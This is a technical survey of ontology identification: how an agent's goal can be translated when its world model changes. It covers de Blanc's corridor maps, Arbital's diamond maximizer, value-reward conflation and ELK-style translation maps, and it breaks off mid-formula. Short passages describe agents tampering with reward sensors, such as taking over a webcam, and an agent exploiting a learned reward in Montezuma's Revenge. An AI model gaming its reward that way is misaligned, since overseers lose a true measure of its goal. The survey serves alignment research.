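# Carrying an agent's values across a change of world model: behavioural similarity metrics and the alternatives

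## How a goal comes loose when the world model changes

Ontology identification is the problem of keeping an agent's goal tied to the same things in the world while the agent's description of the world changes. An agent that plans ahead needs such a description, called a world model, which specifies what states there are, how actions change them and what the agent observes in each. The states and objects in the model are its ontology, and programmers usually have to write the agent's goal in terms of them. If the agent later replaces its model with a better one that has different states or objects, a change called an ontology shift, the old goal may not rank the new states at all.

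The older name for this problem, "ontological crisis", comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). The paper's example is an agent that has a classical physics model and the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic objects and may not appear in the model at all, which leaves the goal with nothing to refer to.

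One family of methods compares old and new states by how they behave, meaning what signals they give off and where actions lead from them, and gives each new state the score of the old states it resembles. Bisimulation metrics turn this comparison into a distance between states. Whether similar behaviour is enough to carry a goal over depends on what a goal is, as a very small example world can show.

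### A corridor with four cells

In an example from de Blanc's paper, an agent stands in a corridor of four cells, numbered here 1 to 4 from the left. At each step it tries to move left or right, and it stays where it is if an end wall blocks the move. Its goal is to stand at the right end.

The usual way to write this down is as a Markov decision process (MDP). *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) lists its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that scores what happens, a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. In the corridor, the states are the cells and the moves always work. The reward is 1 for each step in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

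De Blanc's agent cannot see its cell number. Its sensor reports "left end", "right end" or "neither", so cells 2 and 3 look the same. This makes the corridor a partially observable MDP, which adds only a set of observations and a function giving their probabilities (*Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The agent now has to work with a belief, which is a probability for each state. If it starts in the middle and sees "neither", it might give cells 2 and 3 a probability of one half each. If it then steps right and sees "right end", it can infer that it started in cell 3.

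Reward differs from value. The value of a state is the discounted total of rewards that the agent can expect from there onward:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

With γ = 0.9 and an agent that always heads right, cell 4 has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Cells 3, 2 and 1 have values 9, 8.1 and 7.29. Cell 3 gives no reward, but its value is close to cell 4's because it is one step away. The value function combines the aim, which the reward function specifies, with facts about where the walls are and how moves work.

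A utility function scores states or whole histories by how well they match what the agent is meant to bring about, whether or not any signal reports it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that in an MDP the reward comes from the environment. Suppose the agent is meant to be in cell 4, and a pressure plate there sends a reward of 1 whenever something heavy stands on it. If a brick is left on the plate, the reward is 1 even when the agent is in another cell and its utility is low.

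### How the states can change

The word "shift" covers several quite different events, and some of them hardly trouble the goal.

| Kind of shift | What the agent finds out | What becomes of the old score |
|---|---|---|
| One state splits into several | Cell 4 is two cells, one against the wall and one a step short of it | Both could inherit the 1, or only the cell against the wall |
| Several states merge | Cells 3 and 4 are one long cell | The new cell inherits a 0 and a 1 |
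| States get new labels | The same four cells appear under other names | The score survives, once someone finds the new name for cell 4 |
| New states appear | Cell 1 has a door to a side room | The old goal has no score for the room |
| The valued object drops out | The corridor is a ring, and its "right end" was a curtain | No state is the right end |

In de Blanc's own example, the corridor turns out to have five cells. Intuitively, the agent should go to the new right end. He allows, as a stretch, that it might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected, but he finds any other answer counterintuitive. The case is easy because the extra cell can be added in the middle, where nothing had a score.

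Harder cases come from science. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the term covers several problems of very unequal difficulty. Sometimes a bridge law links an old term to a new one, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules, and the agent can use the law to translate its goal. Sometimes one old category corresponds to many different arrangements in the new model. Pain is the usual example, since brains in quite different physical states can all be in pain, and no single law identifies the right arrangement. Pärnpuu considers the worst case to be a change like the one from Newton's mass to Einstein's, where the concept's content changes and neither logic nor more data can complete the translation.

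Adding new states to a world model can undermine a goal even if the old states stay unchanged. Pärnpuu imagines an agent that drives people to work because this adds to economic growth. The agent then learns astrophysics and recalculates on the scale of the universe, where each car journey contributes approximately nothing.

An object can also vanish from a world model because it never existed. Pärnpuu imagines a machine built in the Middle Ages to rid the world of disease by killing witches. A better model contains bacteria and viruses but no witches. The sensible course is to return to the purpose of the hunt rather than search the new model for the nearest thing to a witch. This requires that somebody recorded the purpose as well as the target.

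A goal might survive a change of world model if it is defined at the right level. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those containing tables and chairs. Human values are not defined on quarks, so they survive large changes in what physicists think about quarks. Demski and Garrabrant add in a footnote that they would also like to have something to say about shifts at the high level.

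### The diamond maximizer

The best-known thought experiment is meant to isolate this difficulty from all others. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, poses the problem of writing a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The program has unlimited computing power and no rivals. Unlike happiness or justice, diamond looks easy to define, since the program only has to count the carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

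Two gaps remain. First, programmers may not know what the world is ultimately made of. They can define "carbon atom" in terms of "proton" and "proton" in terms of "quark", but "quark" may depend on something nobody has found. Arbital calls this gap "unknown substrate". Second, even programmers who know exactly what diamond is may be unable to find it inside the agent's model. Arbital calls this gap "unknown representation".

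To show what goes wrong, the article supposes programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, a variant of Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its outputs lead to its inputs, while AIXI-atomic considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each simulated atom is a token with a type number, such as 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function measures diamond by counting type-6 tokens whose list holds exactly four type-6 tokens. For each action, the agent calculates the expected amount of diamond over some period, weighting the simulated universes by probability, and it takes the action with the highest total. The article even grants the agent physical laws patched to fit everything the programmers have observed, and a known function from each simulated universe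 to the pictures on its webcam.

Then experiments reveal nuclei. A chemist would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and keep counting carbon atoms. AIXI-atomic cannot, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the outer universe that contains the computer. Arbital gives no prediction of what it would do.

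Widening the set of hypotheses does not help by itself. According to Arbital, if an agent can believe in universes made of quarks but its utility function returns the same constant for all of them, it behaves exactly like an agent that gives those universes probability zero. It still cares only about fundamental carbon, which does not exist.

The agent lacks a rule for translating "type-6 object" into "nucleus with six protons". Arbital calls this the utility rebinding problem and reports no candidate formulas for it. That is a little too strong, since de Blanc had already proposed a way to map one small finite model onto another, though nothing on the scale of physics.

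Even a rule for rebinding the goal would leave a choice about what counts as diamond. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 nuclei have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds and weighs more. The old definition cannot settle whether a diamond made of it counts, because that definition was precise only about the distinctions in a model of atomic physics without neutrons. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People who value whole human minds learn that minds have parts, then meet a creature with some of those parts, and no amount of neuroscience can settle how much they should care about it. Rebinding a goal therefore decides a question of value, and an automatic rule decides it without anyone's input.

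This can happen without a revolution in physics. A realistic agent uses a rough model in which an aeroplane has wings rather than 10²⁸ atoms, and it will revise that model whenever it finds a more efficient one. According to Arbital, the most efficient way to represent diamonds will probably change long before the theory of what diamonds are.

### Arbital's repairs and their limits

The most direct fix is to write the goal in terms of today's physics. This would fix AIXI-atomic's particular failure, but people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and discovering a deeper layer of physics would bring the failure back. According to Arbital, anyone who relies on a fixed physics should at least flag it prominently as an assumption.

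A more promising repair restricts the language in which the agent may frame hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict sensor readings. One such program might predict well by simulating a civilisation whose scientists make the predictions, and no general method could find diamonds in that program. If hypotheses had to be causal models, a goal could at least refer to the cause of a reading. Arbital calls such a restriction a transparent prior. The restriction fails if the language has no natural way to represent the environment, because the best causal model may then be a model of a computer that runs another, unreadable model.

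A transparent prior also leaves the problem of identifying diamonds in the model. One method is to search by description for things made of six each of three kinds of component, each bound to four others of its own kind in a tetrahedron. The search can run again after every update, so nobody needs to know in advance where the model stores diamond. But whoever writes the description has to guess how a future model will represent carbon. Another method is to show the agent labelled pictures and define diamond as their cause, but pictures have many causes, from the light that reached the lens to the geological pressure that formed the stone. Arbital also describes Christiano's hack, in which distant superintelligences that simulate many copies of the agent could make the most probable cause of its data anything they like.

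Both methods can return several candidates. Arbital proposes that the agent then ask its programmers instead of optimising for a mixture of candidates. To do this, the agent has to know what a programmer is. If that concept is defined in terms of carbon atoms too, the change of world model that left the agent unable to identify diamonds also leaves it unable to identify its programmers, so it can't ask them for help.

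According to Arbital, the ideal would be multi-level maps, in which the agent knows that wings consist of atoms but reasons about wings when it designs aircraft. A goal could refer to the upper level and carry over when the lower levels change. Arbital reports finding no formal proposal for probabilistic reasoning on such maps, even with infinite computing power. Demski and Garrabrant likewise find that standard probability theory does not explain well how to move between levels, which do not line up and may contradict each other.

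This problem is easier to handle in a limited system, because programmers can transfer the goal to the new world model by hand if they can read each update as it happens, or if they know that the algorithm keeps certain levels of its representation intact. Arbital therefore counts this among the problems more likely to be averted in practice.

One anonymous commenter on the article goes further and calls the whole problem an artefact of the toy example. The commenter argues that people are tempted to specify diamond directly in a hard-coded ontology because it is so easy to define, but that nobody would do this with a real system. An agent that learned what a programmer is from its perceptions can relearn it by the same mechanism under the new physics. This is a good objection to AIXI-atomic but a weaker one against carbon-14. Relearning recovers the concept only as precisely as the original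 examples define it, and no example labelled before the discovery of neutrons distinguishes the isotopes. The commenter grants that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.

### Why not reward perceptions?

An obvious way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's perceptions, because its sensors keep producing the same kinds of reading whatever it comes to believe about the world. De Blanc notes that a utility function defined entirely on percepts avoids ontological crises, and that AIXI, which maximises the numbers on its reward channel, works this way. In the corridor, the goal "receive the reading *right end*" still applies if there is a fifth cell, and even if the corridor turns out to be a ring, provided the curtain still triggers the sensor.

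De Blanc rejects the escape because the people who build an agent care about changes in its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and it sits in an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. Arbital makes the same point with an agent told to obtain pictures of diamonds, which could build a device that takes over its webcam and shows it such pictures. This goal survives the change of world model, but it was already the wrong goal before the change.

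Replacing reward with a richer score does not automatically help. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from reward signals to a much wider class of utility functions, which assign a utility to each possible history of interaction. Such a history consists of actions and percepts, so it contains only the evidence of diamonds that reached the sensors, not the diamonds themselves.

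To score the world itself, the utility function has to look inside the model. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes this out. Let h be the history of actions and observations, q₀ the most probable model given h, and z a possible history of that model's internal states. Then

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_q₀(h, z)

The agent averages the scores, weighted by how likely each hidden history is. As the subscript on the second u indicates, the scores are defined on the states of q₀, so they no longer apply when new evidence makes another model, q₁, the most probable. Hibbard proposes giving the agent specifications, such as texts, images or tables, which it matches to structures in whatever model it learns. He concedes that the specifications may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching.

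### Which parts of a reinforcement learner break

Current systems already contain goals of both kinds. Dreamer is a family of agents that learn by imagining the results of their actions inside a learned world model. As Oh describes it, an encoder combines each observation with a memory of the past to produce an internal state, a string of numbers that no programmer chose. A dynamics model predicts the next internal state, and a reward predictor estimates the reward from the internal state. The policy and the value function train on the imagined futures, which contain no real rewards, so everything the agent learns to pursue there depends on the reward predictor's estimates.

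Replacing the world model does not affect a reward computed from sensors, such as a game score or the signal from the pressure plate. But the reward predictor fails because its inputs were the old model's internal states, and the value function and policy fail with it. *Fractional Transfer Learning for Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes Dreamer's reward and value models as dependent on the imagined states of one fixed world model.

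Engineers can usually repair this by training again. The same paper explains that the reward predictor is trained on the environment's true reward, so a log of old observations and rewards is enough to fit a new predictor to a new model. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learns its world model from videos and actions before a policy and a reward model are fine-tuned into it, so a new world model would require a new round of fine-tuning. But the log's only record of the goal is the reward signal, so retraining recovers a goal about signals, with the faults that de Blanc found in such goals. If the goal exists only as scores that people gave to states of the old model, there is no log to train on, and someone has to translate the goal into the terms of the new model.

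### Why a copied value function is not a copied goal

Translating the value function would be convenient, because a trained agent already has one and it gives every state a graded score, whereas the corridor's reward function rewards only one cell. If the corridor doesn't change, an agent that receives these values as its reward per step (7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 in the four cells) still walks to cell 4 and stays there.

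Suppose, however, that the new model contains a locked door between cells 3 and 4, and a key in a side room off cell 1. An agent that kept the original reward fetches the key and walks through the door. An agent that treats the old values as rewards can stand still in cell 3 and collect 9 per step, which comes to 90 after discounting. Fetching the key takes seven steps, including a pass through a room that has no score, and brings the total to only about 84, even though the agent then earns 10 per step. So it stays in front of the locked door for ever and achieves nothing by the original goal. The 9 was a forecast based on the right end being one step away. The locked door made that forecast wrong, but the agent still pursues the 9 because it was copied into the new model as a reward.

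Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this confusion in general. A terminal goal is an end in itself, and an instrumental goal is a means to one. Reward should express only terminal goals, while value also credits the means. They say that a substitute reward r̂ conflates the two kinds of goal to degree β if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals (1 − β)r + βV. Here r is the true reward, V is the value function under the best policy, and 0 < β ≤ 1.

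Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and the agent leaves it with a small probability ε per attempt. It leads to an instrumental state with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on to a terminal state. The terminal state gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the start. Take M = 20 and ε = 1/100. The best policy keeps cycling through the states. Each cycle takes 102 steps on average, so the average reward is (20 − 1)/102, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the substitute reward is wrong only in the instrumental state, where it is +1 instead of −1. Under the substitute, cycling averages about 0.21 per step and staying in the instrumental state averages 1. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy in this world can get.

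Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, any fixed minimum level of conflation, however slight, has this result if M is large enough and ε is small enough. When the value function replaces the reward entirely, M only has to exceed (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 for ε = 1/100.

Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem for one artificial world and leave a general version to later work. They consider a world dangerous when it has states with high reward that the agent cannot visit often, and states with high value but low reward that it can. The plain corridor lacks the first kind of state, which is why copying did no harm there. Designers can also give credit for progress safely if they add it in the right form, and the paper cites a classical method by Ng, Harada and Russell that leaves preferences among policies unchanged. The failure has also occurred in the video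 game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top rung because the learned reward was high there.

Learned rewards are a particular concern when carrying a goal across an ontology shift. The common method is to show people pairs of short episodes, ask which they prefer, and assume that they add up the rewards within each episode. But people also consider where an episode leaves them. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose this way, and the comparisons are between single steps from the same state and link up all the states, then with unlimited data the method recovers the value function, up to a constant, rather than the reward. Such a reward model already contains its raters' beliefs about how the world works, which a new world model is supposed to correct.

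### Testing a transferred goal

Any method for moving a goal should at least get the familiar cases right. Where the old and new models describe a situation in nearly the same way, the scores should nearly agree, and the agent in the five-cell corridor should end up at or very close to the right end. This requirement is necessary but rather weak, since the copied value function meets it in the plain corridor, and a goal about webcam pictures meets it as long as the pictures are accurate.

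Split states require more judgement. If someone draws a chalk line across cell 4, both halves should inherit its score, since the line makes no difference to anything. With carbon-14, however, the new distinction might be one that the people behind the goal care about. Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from the part that involves values. The agent would bind the goal at least to carbon-12, detect the doubtful cases, and refer them to a person. A method that gives every fragment its parent's score would settle doubtful cases, such as the question about chimpanzees, without detecting them.

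The transferred goal must also withstand an agent that optimises hard. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this under Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. A score that tracks the real goal across ordinary states may diverge from it in extreme ones, which a strong optimiser seeks out. They show that if the transferred score is off by c on average over some trusted range of actions, and the agent picks at random from the best-looking fraction f of them, it overrates its choice by at most c/f in expectation. On a scale from 0 to 1, an average error of 0.01 is small, but for an agent that picks from the top 1 per cent, the bound is 0.01/0.01 = 1, the entire scale. A full maximiser pushes f towards zero, where the bound guarantees nothing. A low average error on typical states, however large the sample, is therefore no evidence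 that a diamond maximizer will make diamonds.

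## Translating a utility function through a map between two models

When the old goal scores only old states, the simplest way to score a new state is to find the old state it corresponds to and copy that state's score. An ontology map φ specifies the correspondence. It takes a state s of the new model and returns a state of the old one, so the translated utility function is

U_new(s) = U_old(φ(s))

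The map runs from new states to old ones so that every new state gets a score. A map from four old cells to five new ones would leave at least one new cell without a score.

Often no single old state fits. φ can then be random, which means that it returns a probability for each old state o, and the new state gets the average score:

U_new(s) = Σ_o φ(o | s) · U_old(o)

A new cell that corresponds half to cell 3 of the corridor and half to cell 4 gets a score of one half. The formula scores the cell as if it were a coin toss between the two old ones, even though the agent may know its position exactly and the one half only reflects how badly the old categories fit. If φ is not random, all the new states that make up one old state get the same score, so a score that should rise gradually rises in steps.

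De Blanc imagines a programmer who writes a utility function by hand for one model simple enough to understand. Before anyone turns the agent on, a program translates that function to every other model the agent might come to believe. The difficulty is finding φ, the map between the original model and each new one.

### Fitting a pair of maps

De Blanc's method applies to finite state models, which are partially observable MDPs with finitely many states and no reward function. Both models must use the same actions and sensor readings, which belong to the agent's body rather than to its beliefs. The models have nothing else in common at the start, so the algorithm must use these actions and readings to compare them.

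Matrices describe each model completely. Every action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, with one column per state that gives the probabilities of where x leads from that state. In the four-cell corridor, the first column of the matrix for "right" has a 1 in its second row, because moving right from cell 1 leads to cell 2. The last column has its 1 in the last row, because the wall blocks the move. An output matrix A also has one column per state, which gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in that state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. φ is also a matrix, with a column for each new state and a row for each old one.

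De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled the states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the labels, φ should match each state with its twin.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly such a matching.

The second requirement is a special case of the third, so it matters even though an agent has no reason to switch to an identical model. De Blanc expects the third to apply because both models describe the same reality, so both should resemble it and therefore each other. This is reasonable for a corridor model with one cell too few, but much less so for Pärnpuu's witch-hunting machine, whose old model described something that never existed.

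A perfect matching can be reversed, so the method fits a second map from old states to new ones at the same time. De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. With both maps, we can predict what action x does in a new state in two ways. One is to use the new model directly, which gives T₁ˣ. The other is to translate the state into the old model with φ, apply T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. If the two predictions agree for every state and action, the old model can simulate the new one. The same test in the opposite direction checks whether the new model can simulate the old. De Blanc bases his criterion on this idea, which is called bisimulation. The readings must also agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

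To measure "close", he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a true probability distribution P with an approximation Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) )

It is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it grows as Q gives less probability to things that happen under P. Suppose that an action certainly leads to cell 4. An approximation that gives cell 4 a probability of one half has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. At one hundredth the divergence is about 4.6, and at zero it is infinite. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The algorithm then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

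Σ_x D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ_x D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The published formula has one map too many in each sensor term, so the matrix dimensions do not match. De Blanc's description in words gives A₀φ and A₁φ⁻¹ for these terms. The loss does not include the utility function, so the method finds the same φ whatever the agent's goal is.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked why de Blanc had picked this divergence, which is not symmetric (swapping P and Q changes the result). The paper treats each model's own predictions as true and the detour as the approximation, but it gives no reason for preferring this measure. The choice matters because it makes the fit favour vague translations over confident wrong ones. The penalty is infinite if the detour rules out something the model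 predicts, but small if the detour spreads its probability too widely.

### Four cells become five

De Blanc tested the method on the corridor. He used hill climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that lower the loss. This can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, and the program found several of these. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
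|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The map matches the end cells of the old model to the end cells of the new one, and does the same for the cells next to them. The extra cell in the middle corresponds to about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. The old utility was 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere, so the new utility is 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. The agent therefore goes to the new right end, which matches intuition.

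The reverse map is less definite. It sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715 and to the middle cell with probability 0.270, and it treats old cell 3 in almost the mirror-image way. The map spreads its probability because the divergence heavily penalises ruling out a cell the agent can reach. If old cell 3 translated to new cell 4 with certainty, the detour for a move right from new cell 2 would end in new cell 4, and the loss would be infinite because the detour gave no probability to new cell 3, where the agent actually arrives.

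De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is accurate for the old cells, since cells 2 and 3 return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85, but it overstates the recovery of the new ones. The middle new cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276 and otherwise lands on one of its neighbours. Predictions made through the old model are also wrong. When the agent moves right from the middle cell, it reaches new cell 4, but the translated prediction gives that outcome a probability of 0.36 and gives new cell 5 a probability of 0.50. No pair of maps can avoid such errors altogether, because the old model has only four states to represent the new model's five.

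These errors don't affect the goal because it is at an end of the corridor. Only old cell 4 produces the reading "right end", so the sensor terms alone can match new cell 5 to it. The transition terms matter in the middle of the corridor, where the cells look alike and this goal has no score. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether comparing behaviour carries a goal over from one model to the other.

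Suppose instead that the agent was meant to stand in old cell 3. The same φ gives the new cells the scores 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent goes to new cell 4, one step from the right end. That is correct if the programmer chose cell 3 because it was one step from the right end. If the programmer chose it because it was two steps from the left end, the agent should stop in the middle cell, which scores only 0.496. Both descriptions fit the same cell in the old corridor, so the old utility function doesn't show which one the programmer had in mind.

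### Larger models, new sensors and new variables

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he means it only to open the subject. He also says it is not computationally tractable for large models. Its matrices grow with the number of states, and a model with just 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion states. He leaves open how to handle changes in the agent's sensors or motors, models with time steps of different lengths, and continuous states. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought it was premature to look for algorithms while the philosophical problems remain unsolved.

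Later work has made the most progress on replaced sensors. In *Learning to Undo*, Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang (2026) consider a controller trained on one set of readings that must work with another. They assume that the underlying world is the same and that some exact function, the "undo map", turns the new readings back into the old ones. To find this map, their algorithm runs the same random sequences of actions in both versions of the task. It then adjusts a neural network that translates the new readings until their statistics, such as mean and spread, match those of the old readings at each step. The old controller can then act on the translated readings. The algorithm needs no rewards from the new version.

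Mahajan and colleagues tested this on simulated robots and miniature Atari games. Some tasks gave the new version ten times as many sensor readings, and others replaced the readings with camera images. Their method often came close to the best performance with about a tenth of the data required to learn from scratch. They also prove that it needs less data for linear maps and a restricted class of tasks. These results, from tasks much larger than the corridor example, support de Blanc's idea that shared actions can be enough to recover a map without anyone labelling matching states.

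But the experimenters made each new version by transforming the old one, so they knew that a good map existed. In an ontology shift, a good map may not exist, and no exact map between the five-cell and four-cell models preserves the moves. A map's quality also depends on which states were used to fit it. On one task with a fixed budget of steps, 50 action sequences of 50 steps worked better than 500 sequences of 5, possibly because very short sequences do not reach enough states.

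The map also forces every new state to correspond to some mixture of old ones, because each column of φ adds up to 1. This is a weakness when the new state is something like a side room that is unlike anything in the old model. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) describes how to extend a utility function without a map, by splitting it into local terms, one for each variable in a causal graph. Each term depends on its variable and that variable's direct effects. When the graph gains a variable, somebody has to supply a term for it and revise the terms of its direct causes, but all the other terms stay the same. This method requires a new judgement about value where something new has appeared, whereas a map gives the side room the score of whichever cells it most resembles.

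### When the old model is in someone's head

De Blanc's programmer can write down both models and the goal. Jessica Taylor's *A sketch of a value learning sovereign* considers an AI that must learn human values by watching people. The old model is then the person's own representation of the world, which nobody has written down.

Taylor treats an ontology as a partially observable MDP with probabilities for the initial state and a utility function over whole histories instead of a reward. In one example, a vacuum cleaner is in a row of ten squares. A state specifies where the cleaner is and which squares are clean, but the cleaner observes only the square it is on. The utility function adds up the number of clean squares at every step, giving less weight to later steps.

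Let Ω_H be the set of histories in the person's ontology, with utility function U_H, and Ω_AI the set of histories in the AI's. The map φ takes a history ω in Ω_AI and returns a probability distribution over Ω_H, and the AI's utility function is

U_AI(ω) = E[ U_H(φ(ω)) ]

This is the same averaging formula, applied to histories instead of states. Taylor finds mapping states more intuitive and expects the choice to matter little. But mapping histories has an advantage when the models' time steps are unequal, because a step in one history need not match a single step in the other.

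Before it can use the formula, the AI has to infer the person's ontology, their utility function and how they act on both. As Taylor points out, many combinations of the three explain the same behaviour. When Taylor wrote, value-learning algorithms made the simpler assumption that people's values concern states in the AI's own world model. Under that assumption, someone who makes a wrong calculation because they don't know quantum physics appears to want the wrong result. The AI could treat the result as a mistake instead, but to predict such mistakes it would still need to model the person's ontology.

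Taylor is pessimistic about finding a good enough φ. It would have to handle concepts such as human autonomy, which is much harder to recognise in a foreign model than diamond and may not be useful for predicting anything. It would also have to be right almost everywhere, because the AI searches for the highest-scoring history. The plan may fail if φ maps even one history that people would reject on reflection to an attractive one.

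A commenter on the post doubts that such a map could capture human knowledge. Facts about a person's dog follow in some sense from the physical data and the laws of physics, but the person does not represent them as summaries of physical data. If such beliefs are not coarse descriptions of finer states, a function from fine states to coarse ones will leave them out. Taylor agrees that coarse-grained facts would not be enough, and hopes for models that hold concepts at several levels without deriving the higher ones from the lower.

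### Training the map on predictions

Taylor refers to de Blanc for a method of finding φ. Scott Viteri's forum post *REPL's and ELK* proposes training φ instead. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows about the world when people cannot check for themselves. A REPL, or read-eval-print loop, is the cycle in which a programming environment reads a command, evaluates it and prints the result. Viteri's earlier post *REPL's* (2022) describes an agent as three corresponding functions. Read turns the state of the world into an observation, Eval uses the observation to update the agent's internal state, and Print chooses an action.

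Let M be the machine and H the human. The map F takes the machine's internal states to the human's, and the machine's utility is U_H(F(s)), so F plays the part of φ. There are again two routes from a machine state s to a human state:

- Predict, then translate: h₁ = F(Eval_M(s, o_M))
- Translate, then predict: h₂ = Eval_H(F(s), o_H)

The observations o_M and o_H come from the same state of the world. *REPL's and ELK* trains F to minimise

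Dist(h₁, h₂) + λ · |U_H(h₁) − U_H(h₂)|

where Dist is a distance between human states and λ sets the weight of the second term. When both routes always give the same result, mathematicians say that the diagram of the four functions commutes.

Whether the routes can agree depends on what the simpler model records. *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* gives the example of a robot catching a ball. A model that records only whether the robot has caught the ball is little use for predicting whether the robot will have caught it a second later. The ball's coordinates and velocity in the camera image allow better predictions, and its position and velocity in three dimensions allow perfect ones if there is no air. If the human model is like the one that records only the catch, no choice of F will make the two routes agree.

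The second term of the loss takes the goal into account, which de Blanc's loss does not. In *Abstraction, Agents, and ELK*, the full version of the proposal, Viteri explains that predictions should be more accurate where they affect utility. In the corridor, confusing the last two cells would then increase the loss more than confusing two in the middle. But the term only requires the routes to agree with each other. It would not penalise a map that sent every machine state to human states of equal utility, however wrong those utilities were.

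Viteri first tried a pair of maps, one in each direction, but abandoned the approach. The map into human states could encode extra details about the machine's state, and the map back could decode them, so the reconstruction would be perfect without any real translation. De Blanc's pair is less prone to this because his maps are matrices, and four old cells cannot encode which of five cells the agent is in. Neural networks with continuous states have ample capacity to encode such details.

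A single map can collapse. If F sends every machine state to one human state that never changes, both routes always end there and the loss is zero. Viteri considers a possible example of such a state, the belief that the universe has reached heat death, after which nothing happens. This belief is not really fixed, because a person who then sees a sun will give it up. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) explains that a similar problem occurs when programs learn a simplified world model from scratch, because training on prediction error alone leads the encoder to map all states to a single point.

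This answer works in the corridor, where at least one of "left" and "right" moves the agent out of any given cell. It fails in a ring of cells if F may be random, because a uniform distribution over the cells stays uniform whichever way the agent moves. De Blanc's sensor terms would penalise that map if the cells gave different readings. The loss in *REPL's and ELK* does not compare readings directly. Its observations affect F only by changing the human's beliefs, and under some models of people F may fit the loss perfectly while swapping "diamond" and "no diamond".

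### Where the human states come from

A commenter on *REPL's and ELK* objected that the proposal "sneakily avoids some of the hard parts of the problem" because it assumes that someone already knows how to find the state of the world according to the AI and according to the human. A second commenter explained that, in practice, computing h₂ requires putting a human into the state F(s) and observing what the human predicts next. No one can put a real person into a complete translated state of mind, so the training would need a simulated human built to accept such states.

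Viteri replied with an experiment that was still in progress. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule. The "human" sees the majority value in each 5 by 5 block of cells, and the "AI" sees it in each 3 by 3 block. Each learns to predict its own observations, and then F learns to connect them. The experiment tests whether the AI can use F to suggest beliefs that help the human predict better. This would show whether minimising the loss produces a useful map once both sets of states are available, but it doesn't answer the objection, because both agents are programs whose states the experimenter can read and set. The full proposal explicitly makes the same assumption. Viteri takes the human states to be the machine's own simulation of a person, and concludes that they have already been put into a fixed language.

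Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, weaken what one has to know about the human. In their theory, a person judges a course of events by its features. If λ_ω is how strongly feature ω is present and R_ω is how much the person likes it, the total score is

G = Σ_ω λ_ω · R_ω

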